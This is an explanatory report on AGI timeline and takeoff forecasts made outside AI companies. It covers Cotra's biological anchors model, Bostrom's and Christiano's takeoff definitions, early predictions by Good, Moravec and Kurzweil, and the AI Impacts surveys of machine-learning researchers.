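# Forecasts of AGI timelines and takeoff made outside AI companies

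## What is being forecast, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people can. Forecasters try to predict when such systems will exist and how fast AI will improve after that. AI companies make these forecasts, but so do nonprofits, think tanks, academics and forecasting websites. Forecasting outside the companies began with a few individual scientists in the 1960s and is now a small research field. Its estimates for AGI range from the next few years to the next century and beyond. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting the dates of different events.

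### What counts as arrival

AGI has no agreed threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the think tank RAND, lists eight definitions in circulation. One, which uses a phrase from OpenAI's charter, requires systems to do "most economically valuable work" at human level but doesn't specify what "most" covers. A stricter one requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead score AI on ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 27 percent and GPT-5 scores 57 percent.

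"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often use a measurable version, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts often conflate. First, a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people use it widely, in products and everyday work. Finally, it changes the economy enough to show up in productivity or employment. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the third. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both can be right, because a company could have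 the system running in 2030 and employers could need until 2045 to reorganise enough work around it to affect labour statistics.

The length of the gaps between stages is uncertain. When American factories electrified, productivity rose across whole sectors only two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but that figure measures how fast people took up a product, while the factory figure measures how long adopters needed to get more output from a new technology. Cloud software clearly shortens the wait for wide use, but it is much less certain that it shortens the wait for economic change. Sarma and colleagues add, however, that a sufficiently capable AI might help to speed its own deployment.

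People outside the companies may also not see the first stage happen. A developer can hold back a system for legal or strategic reasons, and laboratory tests may not establish whether the system has the broad abilities in question.

### Timelines

In this literature, a timeline is a forecast of when a given capability will first exist. It is usually a probability distribution over years, and people usually quote its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours reports in its survey of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that in February 2026 users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. Shortening this to "AGI in 2033" leaves out most of the forecast, including the even chance that AGI comes later.

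Forecasters arrive at such distributions in different ways. Around the end of 2022, the research institute Epoch AI compared ten forecasts, some derived from explicit models and others based on overall judgement. The models gave very different results. One, based on an estimate of the computation needed to train a system comparable to the human brain, had a median of 2052. Another treated the history of AI research as a series of failed trials and estimated the chance that the next one would succeed; its median fell after 2100. When Epoch AI's staff weighted the models by how much they trusted each, the combined median was 2089, with a 10 percent chance by 2032 and a 10 percent chance of a date after 3022. The judgement-based forecasts, combined in a similar way, had a median of 2045.

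Very late dates came mainly from models designed to leave out most of what is known about current AI systems. This guards against excitement over the latest results, but it also means the forecasts can barely change when the technology improves.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Writers have argued about its speed for years, often using "slow" and "fast" in two incompatible senses.

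The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), measured takeoff by the clock, from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also offered a simple equation for the process, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

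Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If AI systems start to supply that effort themselves, optimization power grows as they improve, and progress speeds up unless the remaining improvements get harder at least as quickly.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19 percent, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. At the roughly 3 percent growth of recent decades, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be by far the fastest economic growth in history.

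Suppose AI somewhat below human level doubles world output between 2030 and 2034, human-level AI follows in 2035, and superintelligence arrives six months later, with output doubling again within the year. On Bostrom's scale this is a moderate takeoff, because going from human-level AI to superintelligence took months. Under Christiano's definition it is slow, because output doubled over four years before it doubled within one. Christiano wanted to capture a dispute that is mostly about whether weaker systems will have transformed the world before AGI arrives, or whether AGI will arrive in a world that still looks fairly ordinary. People who expect a slow takeoff in this sense therefore expect more change from AI, and expect it earlier, than people who expect a fast one.

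AI Impacts, a project that researches AI forecasting, checked Christiano's pattern against estimates of past world output. It looked for any period in which output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period up to four times as long. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution did not meet the test. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would thus have almost no precedent, though estimates of prehistoric output are too sparse to be strong evidence.

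Other writers use different measures. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. Ajeya Cotra, who built the brain-based model in Epoch AI's comparison, prefers to look at physical technology. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all of their intellectual work. People who expect a fast takeoff think the answer is centuries. Those who expect a slow one think AI must first spend years automating the physical side of its own production. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly or not at all.

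Cotra also suspects that the people with the shortest timelines often have a milder version of AGI in mind. This affects how forecasts compare, because lowering the bar for AGI makes the timeline shorter and the takeoff longer even if the forecaster's picture of the future hasn't changed.

### From Good to Kurzweil

Most takeoff forecasts rest on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That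 didn't happen, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. It does, however, leave open how much and how quickly each machine would improve on the last. If each improvement were harder to find than the one before, progress could be slow.

Later forecasters extrapolated from trends in computer hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, nervous tissue whose function robot-vision programs can roughly imitate. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is some 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University,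 expected people to build humanlike machines only when the hardware cost about $1,000, which price trends suggested would happen in the 2020s.

The weak step is the scaling from retina to brain, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation per unit of volume as the retina does. Moravec offered one cross-check, which is suggestive at best. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess.

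Forecasts of when the hardware for AGI will exist also differ from forecasts of AGI itself. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (1999) gave 2040 for a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities, well after the hardware was due. In its short history of the method, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. Other readers think the 1988 forecast was about computing power and pointed to the late 2020s for a personal computer with enough of it.

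The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years before 1950, then every two years, then every year, so the exponential growth was itself speeding up. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used the trend to predict that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, by being indistinguishable from a person in conversation, and that a "singularity", a profound break in human history, would come around 2045.

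AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the arithmetic behind Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity. He projected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, which would add 10²⁶ computations per second of capacity each year, Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, each $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and a year's new hardware would exceed all human brains a billionfold. AI Impacts objects that the calculation gives no reason why the singularity should require a billion times human capacity rather than parity, which would come a decade or so earlier. Kurzweil accepted that hardware was insufficient without software and expected brain research to supply the software in time, but he never gave dates for that part of the argument.

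### A study of 95 past predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on a database of 257 statements about the future of AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. The dates varied widely, with experts often fifty years apart. Predictors most often placed human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. A popular theory that predictors place it just before their own deaths found little support, since only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be used to test it fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

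The best-known result of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts gave almost the same answers, was a mistake. The paper reported that 34 percent of the expert predictions and 39 percent of the others fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong redid the count with better categories. In the new count, 54 percent of predictions by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

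The groups do differ, so the claim that expertise makes no difference has lost its support. The clustering is still there but weaker, at 36 percent of all predictions. Another argument still holds because it does not depend on the spreadsheet. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and nobody forecasting AGI gets any.

### The organisations

From about 2016, organisations began to take over forecasting from individuals. They could ask large groups the same questions year after year, collect data on chips and models, and publish their assumptions for others to criticise. The table lists the organisations that matter most for the rest of this report.

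| Organisation | Founded | Type | Main forecasting work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2014 | Nonprofit research project | Surveys of machine-learning researchers |
| Coefficient Giving | 2014, as Open Philanthropy | Grantmaker | Cotra's and Davidson's models |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Nonprofit research institute | Data on computing power and model capabilities |
| METR | 2022, independent since 2023 | Nonprofit evaluator of AI systems | Measurements of how long a task AI can complete |
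| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Nonprofit research institute | Panels of experts and skilled generalist forecasters |
| Metaculus | 2015 | Forecasting website | Pooled predictions from its users |
| Forethought | 2025 | Nonprofit research group | Analyses of AI speeding up its own development |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Nonprofit research group | The *AI 2027* scenario and the AI Futures Model |
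| RAND | 1948 | Nonprofit think tank | Reviews of forecasting methods, policy exercises |

Little of this work appears in academic journals. Sarma and colleagues found most of it in organisations' own reports, on blogs and discussion forums, and on prediction platforms. One reason is that journals are slow. AI Impacts ran a survey in 2023, and the journal version came out in October 2025. Work published outside journals doesn't have to be refereed before people start to rely on it. Any checking happens afterwards, in public, and only if someone chooses to do it. Grace's correction, for example, came four years later in a blog post, and was possible only because Armstrong and Sotala had released their data. RAND does review its reports internally. Its 2026 report is unusual because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, while human researchers directed,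 checked and revised it.

"Outside AI companies" refers to who publishes a forecast and is responsible for it. This report separates these forecasts from the companies' own predictions because, as 80,000 Hours notes, company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems but also an incentive to talk up their own work when raising money. In early 2025 they said AGI was two to five years away, sooner than most outside groups expected.

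Forecasters outside AI companies can still have ties to them. METR tests the companies' models, and surveys of AI researchers include company employees. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Several of the organisations also share funders and former colleagues with the companies and with one another.

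## Biological anchors: estimating the computation that human-level AI needs

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when computers would match the brain's processing speed, but modern AI systems also have to be trained, which takes far more computation than running them. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and then worked out when a developer could afford it. Open Philanthropy wanted an answer because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, it probably supplied most of the money in AI safety. AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) defines transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster.

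### The brain's computation

Researchers count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. Cotra took the brain's computing speed from a colleague, Joe Carlsmith, whose *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimated it in several ways. The most direct method counts signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and an average synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

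Physics sets a looser upper limit, because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A brain running on about 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. Moravec's extrapolation from the retina, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, falls inside the main range.

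### From running a brain to training one

Cotra's simplest anchor treats growing up as the training run. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, so:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith's main range would widen the lifetime estimate to between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a third of the central figure, and was far below human level. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight and, as Epoch AI notes, put 10²⁴ at its low end. A lifetime's computation may be too little partly because evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, and a developer might need more computation to reproduce some of that work.

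The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every animal nervous system over evolutionary history. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, points out that nematode worms are so numerous that every other animal can be left out of the calculation. The high end of this anchor is 10⁵² FLOP.

Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors between these extremes, which estimate the computation needed to train a neural network about as large as the brain. These estimates depend on what she called the effective horizon, the amount of experience the network needs before it gets feedback on whether it did well. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback immediately, while a system learning to run research projects might not get any for months.

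training FLOP = FLOP per second of thought × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra's central case was a network using 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the brain figure, to allow for human engineers being less efficient designers than evolution. Training it would take about 22 trillion data points. In the short-horizon case, each data point lasts between 1 and 1,000 seconds. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 32 seconds, which gives a total of 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Data points a thousand times longer, about nine hours each, raise the total to 7 × 10³³ FLOP, and data points of a year each raise it to 7 × 10³⁶.

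| Anchor | Basis for the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per data point | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, minutes to days per data point | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, weeks to decades per data point | 15% |
| Genome | Network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, years per data point | 10% |
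| Evolution | All animal nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the model, covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The weights are Cotra's judgement, and no measurement could have supplied them in 2020. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft that year, and his main criticism, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, concerned this way of combining different anchors. But the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and according to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

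### When a developer could afford it

The second half of the model projects three trends. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double about every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result at about the same pace. Spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and would grow quickly until it reached about 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

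If computation per dollar doubled every 2.5 years from 2020, a dollar would buy about 4,000 times as much by 2050, and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed by another factor of 4,000. If 1 percent of GDP is then $500 billion, the largest training run could use the equivalent of nearly 10³⁶ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is enough for the middle estimates for the short and medium horizons but not for the long one, which is why the median forecast is about 2050. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15 percent. The model's distribution is wide, and according to Epoch AI's summary, it leaves a 22 percent chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century.

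Cotra (2020) asked readers of *Draft report on AI timelines* not to spread the key charts on social media, since the conclusions weren't Open Philanthropy's official view and might contain errors. The forecast assumes that nothing from outside interrupts AI research. One reader of Cotra's later update objected that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, a forecast that left out regulation would have missed one of the most important factors.

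### How 2026 models compare

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, that figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov said Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

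A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has used 100 times the central estimate of the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. Across Carlsmith's range, that amount equals anywhere from one lifetime to 10,000, so the comparison can't establish that AI has overtaken the brain. But the lifetime anchor failed as a forecast of what 2020 methods could do, because GPT-3's training had already used close to the central estimate without producing human-level AI.

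Cotra stated the other anchors in FLOP at 2020 efficiency, so comparing 2026 models with them requires an adjustment. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a rate discussed below, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 was equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020. That is still a hundred times below the middle of the short-horizon anchor and 100,000 times below the middle of the medium-horizon one. If models trained with this much computation can do most cognitive work, Cotra's central requirements were far too high. The comparison doesn't show whether they can, because the anchors are guesses about how much computation is needed and Kaplan's figure measures only how much is used.

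Outsiders also have trouble measuring that input. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but lowered the guess after Kaplan's statement.

### Cotra's move to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and more than doubled her estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2036, to 35 percent.

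The biggest reason was a change in what AI had to do. In 2020 Cotra had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 Cotra thought automating most of the work of AI research itself would be enough, a possibility Cotra returned to in a November 2026 analysis of research speed at Anthropic. If AI speeds up its own field tenfold, ten years of work towards an AI scientist would take one year. Automating one field should need a smaller model than automating all of them, and programming gives quick feedback, which favours the short horizon. Cotra had also expected AI to need computation-heavy training in how to learn new skills efficiently, but by 2022 thought the first transformative systems could do without it.

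The ten-year shift therefore comes partly from an easier target and partly from evidence that deep learning had kept improving with scale and that some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. Cotra had also underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. In the model, that error is equivalent to about eight years of falling hardware prices.

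One change instead moved the forecast later, and it exposes a weakness in the method. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been training models that were too large on too little data. Cotra's model bases the network's size on the brain, so needing more data for a network of that size raised the estimated cost of transformative AI. A reader replying to *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* thought this was backwards, since the study had shown developers how to get better models from the same computation.

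Another reader pointed out that the new numbers implied a chance of almost 4 percent a year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1 percent a year in the 2040s. Cotra defended the general shape, though not the exact figures, on the grounds that rapidly rising spending was making training runs much larger each year, and that spending couldn't keep rising at that rate once companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on each run. Cotra also acknowledged social pressures on the forecast in both directions. A large revision would make the 2020 estimate look worse, which discouraged changing it, but most of Cotra's friends and colleagues already believed in short timelines.

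### Does biology constrain AI at all?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He argued that AI developers will use a different method from the brain's, and that nobody can infer from neurons how much computation it will require. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI by asking when computers could draw that much power. Engineers learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, and a trend in engine power would not have captured what they learned.

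Cotra's model accounts for algorithmic progress by steadily lowering a computation requirement based on biology. Yudkowsky expected a new approach to make that requirement irrelevant. He also expected AGI before 2050 because, if existing methods would take until then, researchers had decades to find better ones.

Karnofsky replied that the report was better at bounding timelines than at pinpointing them. If training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, and developers could afford it by the middle of the century, a cleverer method would only make AGI arrive sooner. On this reading, Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to expect AGI before the report's median date, and the report is still evidence against the view that AGI is centuries away.

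This is a good defence, but of a weaker claim. The bound holds only if brute force would eventually work, and Cotra gave about an 80 percent chance that scaling up 2020 techniques would work without an astronomical amount of computation. A late bound also doesn't support the early part of the distribution. That part mattered most to people who used the report to plan, because they needed to know how likely AGI was in the next ten or fifteen years.

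So far the evidence favours Yudkowsky on when human-level AI will arrive and Cotra on how. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI has improved mostly along measurable trends since 2020, with no change of method as large as Yudkowsky seemed to expect. The closest to such a change is letting models reason at length before they answer, a technique that spread in 2024.

### Forecasting without the brain

Forecasters can avoid Yudkowsky's objection by measuring AI systems directly, as Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI did in the Direct Approach (2023). Their method starts from a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Some loss is unavoidable because human writing is never fully predictable. The rest, called the reducible loss, measures how much the model's text differs statistically from human text.

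Barnett and Besiroglu's argument uses a hypothetical perfect judge who reads a document and tries to work out whether a person or a model wrote it. If the model's reducible loss is 0.001 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information), the judge gains that much evidence from each token on average. Reaching odds of nine to one takes about 2.2 nats, or about 2,200 tokens. They reasoned that if even this judge can't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's over the length of a whole paper, the model can do the paper-writing part of a scientist's job. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between computation and loss, then give the computation needed to train such a model.

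Under the scaling law in the Chinchilla study, cutting a model's reducible loss tenfold, which lets it pass as human for ten times as long, takes about three million times as much computation. Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted their estimate because real readers are much worse than a perfect judge at telling a model's writing from a human's. They treated the result as an upper bound, because a model might do the work well without imitating human writing so closely.

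The Direct Approach replaces guesses about neurons with measurements of AI, but it still has to assume which length of text matters. It also misses a large part of recent progress because, as Kaplan points out, the kind of loss it uses doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), also for Open Philanthropy, is the failed-trials model from Epoch AI's comparison. Its simplest version ignores computation and generalises the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. If *n* attempts have failed and the first had a chance *p* of succeeding, then:

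chance of success within the next *m* attempts = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1)

The calculation counts each year since AI became a field in 1956 as one attempt to build AGI. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 more attempts would follow by 2036. Laplace's original rule sets *p* at one half, which puts the chance of AGI by then at 16 ÷ 81, or about 20 percent. But it also implies that AI researchers had an even chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson preferred a first-year chance of around 1 in 300, which lowers the result to 16 ÷ 379, or about 4 percent.

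Davidson also tried counting attempts by the number of researchers or the amount of computation, which gives recent years more weight because both have grown quickly. Combining the versions gave a probability of AGI of about 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. The method is a useful check on anyone who gives AGI almost no chance because they claim to know nothing about its timeline. But its answer depends heavily on *p*, and the failures provide little evidence about what *p* should be. Epoch AI's staff gave the method 28 percent of the weight, compared with half for Cotra's model.

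### The inputs that were most wrong

By 2025, enough data existed for John Crox to compare Cotra's trends, and the similar ones in Davidson's later takeoff model, with figures from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute (the computation used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year. In Cotra's model, effective compute had to grow by roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the observed rate.

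Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, and so more or less anticipated the boom in data centres. The model's biggest mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra forecast that algorithmic efficiency would grow by 30 percent a year, but it grew by about 200 percent. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for roughly three quarters of the forecast's shortfall. The model also left out the lengthening of training runs, which was a smaller mistake.

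The 30 percent came mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, both then at OpenAI. They retrained image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019 to see how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The computation needed halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to about 2.5 years because she reasoned that researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can aim at directly. Her adjustment made the estimate less accurate, but most of the error came from the study's figure, since halving every 16 months is an improvement of only 68 percent a year.

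Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced models had much more room to improve. Some techniques may also help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a 10²⁰ FLOP training run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. Tests on small image models would miss most of that gain.

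Cotra wrote in the report that algorithmic progress was the model's least researched component. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited this at the time, mainly to argue that the model's conclusion depended on computers continuing to get cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later pointed out more generally that Cotra had used wide ranges for the brain's requirements but single values for the rates of progress, so the model couldn't show how much sooner AGI might come if one of those rates was wrong. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's takeoff model, the model's estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

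## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers

Another way to forecast AGI is to ask the people who build AI. AI Impacts ran some of the largest such surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, all led by Katja Grace. Statements about when "AI experts" expect human-level AI often rely on these surveys.

The closest precedent for these surveys is one from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The median respondent expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. Two years earlier, 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence had given a median of 2050. Attendees of such a conference probably take the idea more seriously than most AI researchers do. Grace's team tried to avoid this selection bias by inviting researchers who had published in the field's main venues, whatever they worked on.

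### Who took part

In 2016 and 2022, the team invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 invitations went to a random half of those who had published there the previous year, and 738 people (17 percent) responded. For 2023, the team added three conferences and a journal, wrote to every author whose address it could find, and offered $50 for taking part. About 18,500 people received invitations and 2,778 (15 percent) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

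The wider invitation list made little difference to the main forecast. In 2023, the dates given by NeurIPS and ICML authors differed from everyone else's by only about three months. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences, but that survey reworded many of the questions, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the AI Impacts surveys.

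### From three answers to one curve

The surveys' main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. This definition is stricter than most definitions of AGI, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper.

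Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve of rising probability. The team fitted a gamma distribution to each set of points. This is a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, and it starts at zero on the date of the survey. The team then averaged the curves:

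P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability of HLMI within *t* years, according to respondent *i*'s curve. The survey's "median" is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent.

A two-parameter curve usually can't pass through three points exactly, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports some bad fits. For example, one respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. The overall forecast barely changed, however, when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly.

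### What the researchers expected

Other respondents dated the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
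| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median forecast for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The 13-year change is too large to be sampling error, but forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later.

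AI Impacts also asked researchers about an intelligence explosion. One group read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 29 percent of them thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about an even chance, and 47 percent thought it unlikely. A second group estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically after HLMI, for example tenfold. The median estimate was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. A third group gave a 10 percent chance of machines vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and 60 percent within thirty.

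So the typical respondent expected AI to far surpass human level, but to take decades to do so. These medians had hardly changed since 2016, even though the expected date of HLMI had changed considerably.

### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

The 2023 forecasts leave 69 years between machines being able to do every task and machines being able to do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The survey assigned the two questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions and not from differences between respondents.

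Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for HLMI and for the automation of all labour differ, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before forecasting when all labour would be automated, respondents did the same for four specific jobs, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Many chose jobs in computing, mathematics or science. These earlier questions may have led them to think about the hardest cases, which the HLMI question did not encourage.

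Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question. 80,000 Hours suggests that they imagined people keeping certain jobs, such as the priesthood, even if machines were better at every task. The instructions excluded both such jobs and delays in adoption, but they are easy to miss. Sarma and colleagues describe the full-automation forecast as requiring economic deployment, although the question was only about feasibility. If specialists can misread the question, respondents who typically spent 16 minutes on the whole survey could have misread it too.

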